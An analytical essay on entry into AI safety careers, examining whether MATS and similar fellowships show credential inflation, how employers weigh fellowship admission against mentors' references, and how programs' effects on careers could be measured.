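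A change in admissions counts as credential inflation only if selectors expect applicants to have completed more programs for the same place and the same work. Other changes can look similar. If more people apply for each place, everyone's chances fall, but that isn't credential inflation unless selectors respond by expecting more completed programs. If the work gets harder, asking for more training is reasonable. And if applicants are better than they used to be, those who get in may have longer CVs even though nobody required it.

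### Acceptance rates at MATS

Ryan Kidd of MATS said the program accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2025 rate includes everyone who entered the first stage. About 7 percent of those who completed every stage got in.

The table fills in most of the rounds in between and adds summer 2026. The first two rows come from *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) and the retrospective on the following winter. Application counts for the next four rounds come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The number of places in those rounds is the number of fellows whom mentors rated, which may miss a few people.

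| Round | Applications | Places | Places as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 13% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 95 | 8% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | about 76 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | about 106 | 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | about 93 | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

Most of the drop in the admission rate happened by summer 2024, and the rate has fallen slowly since. The 33 percent for summer 2022 may not be comparable with the later figures. That year's program began with four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week research sprint, according to SERI (2022), the Stanford group that founded MATS. People entered the main eight-week program only if the sprint went well. If Kidd's 33 percent is the share admitted to the reading stage, a smaller share reached the main program.

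Whether MATS became harder to enter between summer 2025 and summer 2026 depends on which applications count. The 2025 acceptance rate was either 7 percent or 4.3 percent, depending on the count, and the 2026 rate was 5.7 percent. The 2026 rate counts all 2,203 applicants, although only 804 reached the last stage, so 4.3 percent may be the fairer comparison. If so, getting in became slightly easier.

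MATS roughly doubled its places between summer 2023 and summer 2026, while applications rose almost fivefold. If the number of applicants had stayed at its summer 2023 level of 461, the 126 offers in 2026 would have gone to 27 percent of them. Repeat applicants account for little of the growth. MATS counted 1,633 first-time applicants in summer 2026, three and a half times the number of all applicants in summer 2023.

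Higher pay doesn't seem to be the reason either. In 2022, SERI offered $16,000 for the eight-week program, which is more per month than MATS offers for winter 2027. But applying has become easier. In 2022 and 2023, applicants had to answer each mentor's own selection questions, and Rocket and colleagues accepted that this put off some promising people. MATS shortened its application for summer 2026. A shorter form attracts people who wouldn't have completed a long one, and some of them have little chance of a place.

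A falling acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how a good applicant's chances have changed. Suppose 460 people apply for 60 places, 120 of them are strong, and only strong applicants get in. Each strong applicant has a 50 percent chance. Three years later, 2,200 people apply for 126 places. If 252 of them are strong, each still has a 50 percent chance, although the overall rate has fallen from 13 to 6 percent. But if the number of strong applicants has grown as fast as the total, there are 574 of them, and each has a 22 percent chance.

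An applicant's chances can depend as much on the choice of mentor as on the year. Rocket and colleagues reported acceptance rates for winter 2023–24 that ranged from 2.6 percent for one mentor to 33 percent for another. That gap is about as large as the total drop in acceptance rates from 2022 to 2025.

Competition for places can't explain every rejection, because some programs don't fill the places they have. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships, and at least a few governance fellowships, admit fewer people than they have room for. One MATS mentor took nobody in summer 2023 because no applicant met their standards. These programs seem to have a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how many people apply. That standard may be right for the work or too cautious, but the programs are demanding more than before only if they have raised it.

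### What MATS has asked applicants for

MATS's stated requirements bear more directly on credential inflation, and its requirements for having completed earlier AI safety programs have loosened. In late 2021, SERI filled MATS's first round through an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, a forerunner of BlueDot's courses. It asked the course's teachers to suggest promising participants, interviewed those participants, and gave the ones it chose a paid six-week trial.

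When SERI opened applications in 2022, it wanted applicants to know as much as a graduate of that course but no longer required them to have taken it. MATS kept this standard for several years but has dropped it for winter 2027.

By contrast, MATS at first asked for more research experience. In 2022, its ideal applicant had done some technical research, of any level. By winter 2023–24, it wanted experience at a postgraduate level, although some mentors accepted engineering experience instead. It also encouraged people who fell short to apply, noting that many had got in without expecting to. By summer 2026, it described machine learning experience as helpful but not required.

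These changes are only weak evidence against credential inflation in the strict sense. MATS can drop a requirement and still admit mostly people who meet it, especially when it has more than 2,000 applicants to choose from.

### Whether the fellows have become better

If MATS were choosing well from a larger pool, its later cohorts should have been stronger. Mentors' ratings show a small improvement at most. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, MATS reports average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10. Given the spread of the ratings, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the first and last of these cohorts about one time in fifteen.

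The share of fellows rated 8 or higher was 33 percent, 25 percent and 40 percent in the last three cohorts, so MATS's description of the ratings as remarkably stable is a little too strong. (MATS gives 22 percent for summer 2024, but its quartiles imply at least a quarter.) The winter 2026 fellows may have been better, or their mentors may have rated more generously. MATS also warns that it measured the cohorts with different instruments.

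Kidd has argued that fellows' technical ability rose consistently, citing mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs fellows got afterwards. He said this before the winter 2026 cohort, and the ratings from the three cohorts before it don't show a consistent rise. He may have included earlier cohorts, for which MATS's analysis gives no ratings.

Fellows could be improving even though their ratings are stable. Suppose a mentor gives a 7 to anyone about as good as the last few fellows they supervised. If each cohort is better than the one before, the mentor comes to expect more, and the average stays at 7. Mentor selection has also changed. Kidd reported that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27 percent for winter 2026, and more experienced mentors may rate the same work lower.

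Coding scores don't depend on a mentor's expectations. In winter 2023–24, 40 percent of the people MATS accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of the applicants who took the test. Kidd didn't publish the later scores. Higher scores could mean that fellows are better programmers, or that applicants now know to practice for the test. They would also be weak evidence about fellows' research, because coding scores have hardly predicted mentors' ratings.

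The evidence on jobs is even weaker. In an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS recorded a leading AI company for 31 of 33 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort, compared with 15 of 20 from the cohorts of summer 2023 and the following winter. But the summer 2025 fellows had barely finished the program, and about half of the respondents among them seem to have been in an extension, so many of the 31 probably didn't have an ordinary job at one of these companies. Alumni also chose whether to respond, so successful ones were probably overrepresented.

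One of Kidd's critics, who hires for another AI safety organization, thought the typical fellow had clearly become worse. In the critic's experience, half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected this, but agreed that fellows now spend more time on machine learning experiments and less on reading about strategy. He welcomed this change, which he attributed to a shift from theoretical to empirical research.

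They may both be partly right. In 2021, SERI wanted people to reason about AI alignment from first principles, while most of MATS's applicants now choose its empirical track. Getting onto that track probably takes more programming and less knowledge of the arguments about AI risk than getting a place did in 2021. If so, a coding bootcamp has become more useful to applicants and an introductory course less useful, without MATS asking for more overall.

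### More applicants with doctorates

Applicants' education is better evidence that the pool has become stronger. According to MATS's comparison of its cohorts, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 percent in summer 2024 to 24, 27 and then 28 percent in the next three rounds. The share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 percent over the same four rounds.

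The number of doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to about 360, while the number of other applicants hardly changed. MATS had about the same number of fellows in both rounds, so the number of doctoral-level applicants per place rose from roughly two and a half to nearly four. Someone with a bachelor's degree therefore faced tougher competition in winter 2026 than in summer 2024, even though total applications had grown by only 9 percent.

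MATS concluded instead that applicants were becoming less credentialed. This seems to be based on its summer 2026 figures, which don't account for a quarter of applicants.

Among the people MATS admitted, the share who had a PhD or were studying for one rose from 23 percent in summer 2023 to 28 percent the following winter, a difference of about four people. MATS didn't start asking for doctorates, so the rise is probably not credential inflation. The field probably became more attractive to people who already had a doctorate or were working toward one for other reasons.

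A stronger pool could still lead to credential inflation later. Applicants without a doctorate who see more competitors with one may complete ARENA or SPAR to keep up. If enough do, selectors may come to see an application without such programs as incomplete.

### Whether the work has become harder

Hiring managers expect more of junior staff because of AI. In interviews by MATS Research in late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies said their work had completely changed within three years. They were moving toward AI agents that build whole software features on their own. Experienced engineers could spot and fix badly designed code from an agent, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced software that someone else had to rewrite.

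The organizations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. They expected research judgment and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. These were forecasts, and MATS hadn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had been. The interviewees were describing jobs, but fellowships that prepare people for those jobs have reason to look for the same skills.

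OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more recent measure of how quickly agents are taking over such work. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for all of the increase.

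A supervisor might give a new researcher tasks of this length for a morning or a day. As agents take on more of these tasks, a junior researcher has to offer something else. In the same report, the median OpenAI researcher would rather have lost 40 percent of their team's staff than its coding agents. But OpenAI also put more effort into safety work during 2026, partly by hiring, so the need for people in the field hasn't simply fallen.

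MATS's acceptance rate had already fallen to about 8 percent by summer 2024, so automation came too late to explain most of the drop. It better explains any tightening of admissions from 2026 on.

Harder work would also justify only some kinds of preparation. If employers need people who can tell a promising research question from a dull one, a long project with an experienced mentor might help more than a second bootcamp in writing standard machine learning code, which won't help much. If selectors cited automation as a reason to expect applicants to have completed more programs of every kind, that would still be credential inflation.

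Another reason for high standards, according to MATS's interviewees, is that organizations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire those who can work alone from the start. A new hire gets less help with the research than before, even though the research may be no harder. Asking for more experience makes sense for each organization, although the field as a whole might do better to train more supervisors.

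### Comparison with college degrees

Credential inflation is easier to show for college degrees than for AI safety programs, because job advertisements state the requirement and researchers can compare it with the education of people already doing the job. *Dismissed by Degrees* (Fuller and Raman, 2017) reports that 67 percent of American advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while only 16 percent of working production supervisors had one. Some of the jobs may have become more technical, but that doesn't easily explain a gap of 51 percentage points when most of the people doing the work had no degree.

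*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) found that employers raised their education and experience requirements when more people were looking for work. They did so even when the extra workers were troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, whose arrival was unrelated to how difficult the jobs were. This suggests that a surplus of applicants can raise requirements even if the work gets no harder. If AI safety programs respond in the same way, the growth in applications to MATS is itself a reason to expect some credential inflation.

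Employers have since dropped many of these degree requirements, with little effect on who gets hired. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) found that when advertisements for a job stopped asking for a degree, the share of new hires without one rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. The change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in a year. MATS tells applicants that they need no AI safety experience, but this may likewise have made little difference to whom it admits.

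The comparison with degrees fails in other ways too. A degree takes about four years and often leaves people in debt, while a BlueDot course is free and takes at most 40 hours. A company that requires a degree can reject everyone else without looking at their work. MATS tests its applicants, so someone who hasn't done an earlier program can still show what they can do. And no fellowship seems to have suddenly started requiring an earlier program, the way job advertisements have with degrees.

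### Comparison with research posts before an economics PhD

A closer parallel is the pre-doctoral post in economics. Many applicants to leading American PhD programs now first spend one or two years as full-time research assistants, either to a professor or at a central bank. Universities rarely require this, just as MATS doesn't require SPAR. Applicants take the posts to learn to handle data and to get a reference from an economist admissions committees know.

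The same competing explanations apply in economics. Research there relies more on large datasets and programming than it used to, so new students may need more preparation. But professors also want skilled assistants, and applicants without a well-known referee want to catch up with those who have one. Once many applicants have done a pre-doctoral post, a student applying straight from college may look less prepared, even if they would have been admitted in the past.

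These posts add two years, more than two and a half times the 39 weeks that a BlueDot course, ARENA and SPAR together added to the path to MATS in the earlier example. They also pay a salary throughout, while the three programs pay nothing beyond expenses.

Unlike MATS, leading economics departments admit a fairly steady number of students, so an extra credential mostly changes who gets in. MATS has doubled its places since 2023 and moved to three cohorts a year. If places keep growing, applicants will feel less pressure to complete extra programs. Pre-doctoral assistants also mostly work on a professor's project, whereas MATS fellows often shape their own, so a year as an assistant may be weaker evidence of whether someone can work independently.

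### What would settle the question

MATS's acceptance rate fell mostly because applications grew, and the rising share of applicants with doctorates suggests that the pool also got stronger. Harder work is a plausible reason for higher standards from 2026 on. The record doesn't show that MATS now demands more completed AI safety programs for the same place, but it is poorly suited to detecting such a change.

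Year-by-year figures for the number of earlier programs per admitted fellow are missing. Clay's figures combine all years, and MATS's summer 2026 data can't be used because of the error in its form. MATS kept résumés from at least the two rounds before that and already uses language models to grade applications, so it could probably count the programs listed on those résumés.

An increase in that average wouldn't by itself show that MATS demands more. There are more programs than in 2022, so applicants of every quality, including those MATS admits, have probably taken more of them. A better test would compare similar applicants in different years. Suppose applicants with one earlier program and a middling research score had a 20 percent chance of admission in 2024, but applicants with the same score needed two programs for that chance in 2027. If mentors also judged the work to be no harder,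 that would be credential inflation.

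## How employers use fellowship admission and mentors' references

Employers can use admission to a fellowship as a filter, interviewing someone because MATS or Astra accepted them. They can also treat the fellowship as a long period of observation and ask the mentor what the person was like to work with.

An employer who filters on admission to MATS relies on a decision made before the fellowship began, so the filter doesn't account for the months of research that followed. A mentor's reference can also distinguish one fellow from another, which admission can't do because MATS admitted them all.

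In the earlier example, a program admitted 95 people, of whom 50 were strong. An employer who goes by admission alone has a 53 percent chance of picking a strong one. Suppose mentors strongly recommend 80 percent of the strong fellows and 20 percent of the others. They recommend 40 strong fellows and nine others, so a recommended fellow has an 82 percent chance of being strong, compared with 22 percent for a fellow without a recommendation.

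An employer learns little from a mentor's recommendation unless the mentor is selective. If mentors recommend 95 percent of the strong fellows and 85 percent of the others, a recommendation raises the chance that a fellow is strong from 53 to 55 percent.

Even a careful mentor's reference isn't fully independent. MATS mentors rank the applicants they want, so a mentor who gives a reference is often judging their own choice. Mentors presumably also want their fellows to find jobs. An employer who has hired a mentor's fellows before can compare the mentor's earlier references with how those fellows performed.

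### What hiring managers told MATS

The hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 trusted a calibrated reference, or their own experience of working with a candidate, more than credentials, interviews or publications. MATS Research attributed this preference to the shortage of supervisors. Even employers with money to hire felt they had to avoid bad hires, who would take up supervisors' time.

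A reference can also give details that a publication record leaves out. A paper with four authors doesn't show which of them noticed a mistake in the first experiment, or how much the mentor had to help.

MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since it asked for donations at the end of the report that described fellowships as crucial to hiring. But some of the findings don't favor a fellowship provider, including the low weight on credentials and the complaint that three months is often too short to judge someone. The study is also a summary of the sole interviewer's impressions. It doesn't report how many interviewees held each view, and none of them had to show how they had made an actual hire.

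The interviews revealed an exception. An outside fellowship helps little with engineering jobs that involve building safety measures into AI companies' products without making the models worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can learn this work outside the companies, according to MATS, and the companies mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Fellows with a specialty such as evaluating language models may still be considered for research posts. The companies rely on observation for the engineering jobs too, since they have usually watched their own engineers for much longer than a mentor watches a fellow.

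Internal limits on staff numbers kept some larger organizations from hiring even when they had enough supervisors, so a better reference wouldn't have helped anyone get a job there.

MATS spoke to fewer people in governance, who wanted both policy knowledge and direct experience of government, because many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. For these jobs, a reference from someone in a congressional office may help a candidate more than one from a research mentor. Fellowships that place people in government, such as Horizon and TechCongress, give candidates a chance to earn such a reference.

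### Filters for large numbers of applicants

Employers can't call a referee for everyone who applies. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post, according to a second set of interviews, from 2026, with the 18 career changers described earlier and seven organization leaders and talent practitioners. Estimates of how long employers spent on each applicant ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, which comes to between six and 56 hours for 670 applications. A half-hour call to one referee for each applicant would take 335 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

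Employers therefore have to shorten the list before they call anyone, and looking for a familiar program is a quick way to do it. The interviews suggest that some employers do something similar. Five people on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that mostly tested whether applicants had been to the community's events, taken part in its programs and learned its vocabulary. Three organizations had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Nine of the candidates didn't know what employers were looking for.

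This may conflict less than it seems to with what MATS heard about credentials, because employers may use the two kinds of evidence at different stages. A familiar program could get someone onto the shortlist, and a mentor's reference could then decide who gets the job. The studies also covered different kinds of work. MATS asked mainly about technical research, while the career changers came from fields such as law, government, communications and operations. Employers can test whether someone writes good code, but it is much harder to test whether they care about AI risk, and taking part in programs is at least some evidence that they do.

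Past involvement in AI safety is poor evidence of how much people from other fields care about it. Someone with 15 years in public health may care just as much as a recent BlueDot graduate, but will have had less reason to attend the right events. One experienced product manager was advised to show initiative by building something, but couldn't find anyone who would say what kind of project would count.

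Employers also had trouble with ordinary résumés. One organization found that candidates with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well. Recruiters met applicants whose résumés fitted the job description almost too well, and who couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. If AI tools make such résumés more common, employers will have more reason to value a fellowship, which they can confirm with one email, and to ask the mentor what the person did there.

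Relying on references has drawbacks for the people who need them. One interviewee held back criticism of organizations that might act as references, because those organizations were in close contact with others the interviewee might apply to. Fellows are in much the same position with their mentors. A fellow who gets on badly with a mentor may finish the program with the fellowship on their CV but no one to give them a reference.

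### What MATS alumni think helped them

Fellows' accounts don't show that references matter more than the credential. MATS asked in its 2025 alumni survey how the program had made a difference, and the 123 people who chose to respond gave these answers.

| What alumni credited | Number |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
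| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS wrote that alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger résumé, and named skills less often. Its own counts put skills first.

The answers add up to 126, so at least a few people gave more than one. Skills were the most commonly named benefit, but only about a quarter of respondents named them. MATS doesn't report how many people skipped the question.

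More alumni credited their résumé than a mentor's reference, but the difference is only nine people and could easily be due to chance. The survey probably misses some of the effect of references. A fellow may never hear that their mentor spoke to a friend at another organization, and a mentor who hires their own fellow doesn't need to write a reference. Alumni can also be wrong about why they got a job.

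### What job adverts ask for

Employers rarely name fellowships when they advertise research jobs. Of the six employers in the table, only the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, lists one as a criterion. The entries come from UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), a 2026 hiring post by Google DeepMind's safety team, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*, Redwood Research's *Careers* and an advert from Anthropic for a safety research engineer. METR, FAR.AI and Redwood are nonprofit research organizations.

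| Employer | Program named as a criterion | What the employer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | MATS "or similar", as a useful signal | A record of relevant work; for scientists, research experience with language models |
| Google DeepMind | None | Commitment to the mission, initiative, teamwork |
| METR | None | A mix of research judgment, execution and software engineering |
| FAR.AI | None | Significant experience in software engineering or machine learning |
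| Redwood Research | None | Deep interest in AI safety; technical experience for technical roles |
| Anthropic | None in the main criteria | Engineering and research experience, some familiarity with AI safety research |

UK AISI mentions MATS only for research scientists, not for research engineers, and doesn't expect anyone to meet all of its optional criteria. Redwood doesn't ask job applicants for a fellowship, but it directs people who want one to MATS and Astra.

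Adverts show that several employers have ways to judge skill that don't depend on seeing MATS on a CV. METR evaluates candidates "primarily through work tests", and its *Careers* page says that most in-person trials last about two days. FAR.AI uses a 72-minute programming test, two interviews and a paid trial of up to a week. An employer who has worked with someone for a week has less need to know how MATS judged their application. However, adverts can't show how a recruiter reacts to a CV with MATS on it, and a fellowship could still help a candidate get as far as the trial.

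Google DeepMind finds commitment to the mission especially hard to judge from a CV. It asks applicants whose jobs haven't clearly dealt with extreme risks from AI to write a note explaining why they want to start working on those risks now. A member of staff reads every note. A fellowship would presumably help an applicant show commitment, but a good note might too.

Other employers welcome newcomers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* invites people whose earlier work was outside safety. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, requires no formal background for its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* role and welcomes self-taught applicants. An earlier Apollo advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, also welcomed them but required experience in empirical research on subjects such as scheming. Few people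 can get that experience alone, so an employer can leave fellowships out of its adverts and still ask for experience that people mostly get in them.

### Fellows hired by their hosts

Some employers run a fellowship themselves or provide its mentors. They don't need a reference, because their own staff have seen the fellow's work.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in 2025 that most of its team had first come as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, so that both sides could be sure of the fit. It would also hire people directly, but set much higher requirements for them. Ten weeks of observation evidently let ARC hire people it would otherwise have turned down.

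Anthropic hires a large share of its fellows. When it advertised the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it said that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. In a June 2026 advert for economics and policy fellows, it said that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had received offers. More recently, Anthropic reported that over 35 percent of past fellows had actually joined it full-time to work on AI safety, which would be about 70 people if nearly all of the 200 or so fellows had finished by then.

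Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job, and most don't end up working there, so admission to the fellowship isn't enough to get hired. But admissions still eliminate most of the candidates. For the fall 2025 cohort, Anthropic chose 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications. If 40 percent of them got offers, four months of observation then narrowed the 32 to 13. Rejected applicants could still apply to Anthropic directly, but without a mentor there who knew their work.

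Constellation, an outside organization, managed the applications and interviews for the 2026 cohorts of Anthropic's fellowship, although Anthropic's researchers may have made the final choices. Constellation also runs Astra, and some of Astra's listed mentors take part through fellowships that OpenAI and Anthropic run in collaboration with Constellation. An employer who sees both Astra and Anthropic's fellowship on a CV shouldn't assume that two unconnected organizations assessed the person.

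Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It expects many fellows to join the organizations that take part in the program, but it doesn't say how many have. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt had a mentor from Redwood, later got a job there and now runs a team. Bhatt also mentors fellows for both Astra and MATS, and MATS's *Redwood Research* describes a stream with several Redwood mentors. This lets Redwood observe possible recruits in two fellowships that it doesn't run.

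OpenAI started its own fellowship in September 2026. The first cohort doesn't finish until February 2027, so it is too early to know how many fellows OpenAI will hire.

A host's hiring decisions also affect what other employers can infer from the fellowship. Suppose that 17 of 32 fellows (53 percent) are strong, and the host hires 13 people, 12 of them strong. Only five of the remaining 19, or 26 percent, are strong. Another employer who sees the fellowship on a CV and assumes 53 percent will be too optimistic about the fellows still looking for work. But it would also be unfair to assume the host rejected them all, since some fellows turn down offers or don't want to work for an AI company. The mentor usually knows why a fellow didn't join the host, which is another reason to ask the mentor.

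### Generalist jobs

Employers have fewer mentors to ask when they hire generalists, such as program managers, operations staff, grantmakers and chiefs of staff. About seven fellowships train people for work other than research, with around 300 fellows expected in 2026, according to people who run such programs. They count about 20 research fellowships, with seven or eight times as many fellows.

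Research fellowships could in principle prepare generalists too, but they select strongly for research skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that a generalist's most promising way to get a job is probably through personal connections. This is an impression from reading and conversations, not from hiring data. One common route is to run a good university group and hope an organization notices.

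Generalist posts often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers say that hardly any are suitable. By one account, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract five or fewer. But "qualified" here means competent, committed and knowledgeable about AI safety. People outside the field can't easily acquire that knowledge without a program or a job in it, so the shortage results partly from how employers define "qualified". However, one hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance.

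Some jobs require more knowledge of the field than others. Organizations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, since their work is much the same anywhere. A program manager has to make more decisions that depend on knowing the field.

Job adverts reflect this difference only roughly. For its *Program Manager* role, MATS asks for two to five years of experience in areas such as project management or hiring, and for broad familiarity with AI safety. For its *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager* role, FAR.AI requires strong motivation to work on AI safety but treats knowledge of the field, from work or study, as a bonus. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, wanted its chief of staff to have more context on the future of AI than it wanted for some other posts. UK AISI assesses candidates for non-technical jobs using a CV, two to four interviews and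 sometimes a presentation or take-home task.

A former manager who saw a candidate run a conference on a tight budget can give an employer useful evidence about their work, while a friend who met them at a few events can mostly confirm that they know the right people and seem to care. Employers who accept a recommendation from such a friend are selecting for connections that people outside London or the Bay Area will find hard to make.

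A few programs now let experienced staff observe generalists at work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a stream in which fellows help Coefficient Giving's staff assess funding proposals. Astra has taken fellows in fieldbuilding, which covers work such as running training programs and advising donors. One of them wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Astra had provided a mentor, connections and six months of full-time professional development, and that they couldn't imagine entering fieldbuilding from outside without something similar.

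Constellation and Kairos, a nonprofit that supports university AI safety groups, planned a three-month residency for generalists in summer 2026. Residents would run their own projects, such as a conference or a recruiting system for small organizations, with mentors from places like Redwood and METR. The residency had room for 15 to 30 people, far fewer than the hundreds who may apply for a single generalist job.

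## Whether completing a program changes a career or only marks who was chosen

Fellowships often advertise how many of their graduates work in AI safety. Those graduates may have succeeded partly because the program gave them skills, contacts, references or a useful name on their CV (a treatment effect), and partly because it picked people who would have done well anyway (a selection effect). Employers can use the credential either way, but an applicant deciding whether to spend three months on a fellowship, or a donor deciding whether to fund one, needs to know how much difference the program makes.

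### Placement rates

A program's placement rate is the share of its graduates who find work in the field. Suppose a fellowship admits 60 people, 42 of whom would have found AI safety jobs without it, and 48 have such jobs afterwards. Its placement rate is 80 percent, but it helped only six people find jobs. A second fellowship also admits 60 people, of whom 12 would have found jobs anyway and 30 have jobs afterwards. It helped 18 people, even though its placement rate is only 50 percent.

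Nobody can observe how many fellows would have found jobs without the program, so the best substitute is to follow similar people who didn't take part. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot and Astra. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses. Two programs gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave its full cost per outcome, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

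In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 people (46 percent) answered. MATS reported that 78 percent of them were working on AI alignment, with 49 percent in jobs or internships and 29 percent working as independent researchers. The share among all the alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the about 85 who didn't answer worked on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them did. People with good news are probably more likely to answer, so 78 percent may be too high.

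The survey also asked alumni what would have happened without MATS, and 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Thomas-Walters objected to combining these answers, since someone who says "possibly" may think that outcome unlikely. She also noted that 30 percent of alumni would have come without a stipend, and thought these motivated people were the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This is plausible, but their willingness to work unpaid also shows how much they expected to gain from MATS.

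BlueDot's claim that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" is harder to interpret. Thomas-Walters pointed out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates the figure covers or explain how it collected the data. For example, if 200 of 1,000 graduates answered a survey and 50 of them had such roles, BlueDot could report 25 percent even though it knew of such roles for only 5 percent of its graduates. Even a complete count would include people who were already changing careers. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses, similarly wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them.

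After the audit, ML4Good, which wasn't one of the 17 programs, published an impact assessment with a survey response rate and full costs. The assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

### Why MATS doesn't want to randomize places

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He said its main aim is not to get people hired who otherwise wouldn't have been, though he thought it had done this for many alumni. He also argued that if the strongest applicants had a better option, such as going straight into a job, they would presumably take it. In the alumni survey, 10 percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

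Helping people find jobs sooner is also a treatment effect, and researchers could measure it with a comparison group. If fellows took an average of eight months to find a job and similar rejected applicants took 14, the fellowship would have saved six months. A count of how many people had jobs two years later could miss this, because by then both groups might be employed.

One commenter on the audit proposed that MATS choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. A lottery would separate the program's effect from the effect of selection, since the applicants admitted and those turned away would be alike on average. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years until AI matches human abilities, so every cohort counts. Mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and might leave if MATS gave them people they hadn't picked. MATS would also have to wait for an answer,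 because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

Kidd's point about mentors is a serious objection to a lottery over the whole applicant pool, but less so to a small lottery. A mentor who can't decide between two applicants for the last place could let MATS toss a coin. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency is a reason to use past data, which would not require MATS to change who gets a place. MATS already has scores and contact details for the people it rejected.

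Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed evaluations of MATS without publishing them. The evaluations may contain better evidence than the surveys, but applicants and other donors can't use it.

### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed using a method called regression discontinuity. The reasoning is that an applicant who scores 70 is probably much like one who scores 69, even if a program admits only the first. If their careers then differ sharply, the program is the likely reason.

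In a hypothetical example, several programs score their applicants on a common scale from 0 to 100 and admit everyone who scores at least 70. Before looking at anyone's career, evaluators choose an outcome, such as working full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. They then look up that outcome for all 1,100 applicants and group the results by score.

| Score | Decision | Applicants | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
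|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Rejected | 600 | 48 (8%) |
| 60–64 | Rejected | 100 | 26 (26%) |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| 70–74 | Admitted | 100 | 49 (49%) |
| 75–79 | Admitted | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| 80 and above | Admitted | 100 | 60 (60%) |

54 percent of the admitted applicants work in AI safety, compared with 13 percent of the rejected ones. The 41-point gap combines the effect of selection with the effect of the program, because the admitted applicants were better to begin with.

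The evaluators therefore compare only the groups next to the cutoff, which narrows the gap to 19 percentage points (49 percent against 30). Part of this gap is still selection, since applicants who score 70 to 74 are slightly stronger than those who score 65 to 69. On each side of the cutoff, the share working in AI safety rises by about four points for every five-point rise in score. About 34 percent of the group just above the cutoff would therefore be expected to work in AI safety without the program. The actual figure is 49 percent, so the program's estimated effect is 15 points.

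This estimate is sound only if admission is the only thing that changes abruptly at a score of 70. The evaluators should check that applicants on both sides of the cutoff had similar backgrounds, and that reviewers didn't raise favorites from 69 to 70. They also need to know what the rejected applicants did next. If many of those rejected by MATS went to Astra instead, the comparison would measure the difference between the two programs' effects, which could be zero even if both programs help.

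MATS has no single admissions cutoff, because each research stream ranks its own applicants. The 63 applicants who were ranked by streams but waitlisted in summer 2026 are a natural comparison group. ML4Good sometimes sets a minimum standard and leaves places empty if too few applicants meet it. Applicants just below that standard should still be similar to those just above it.

### How reliable fine rankings are

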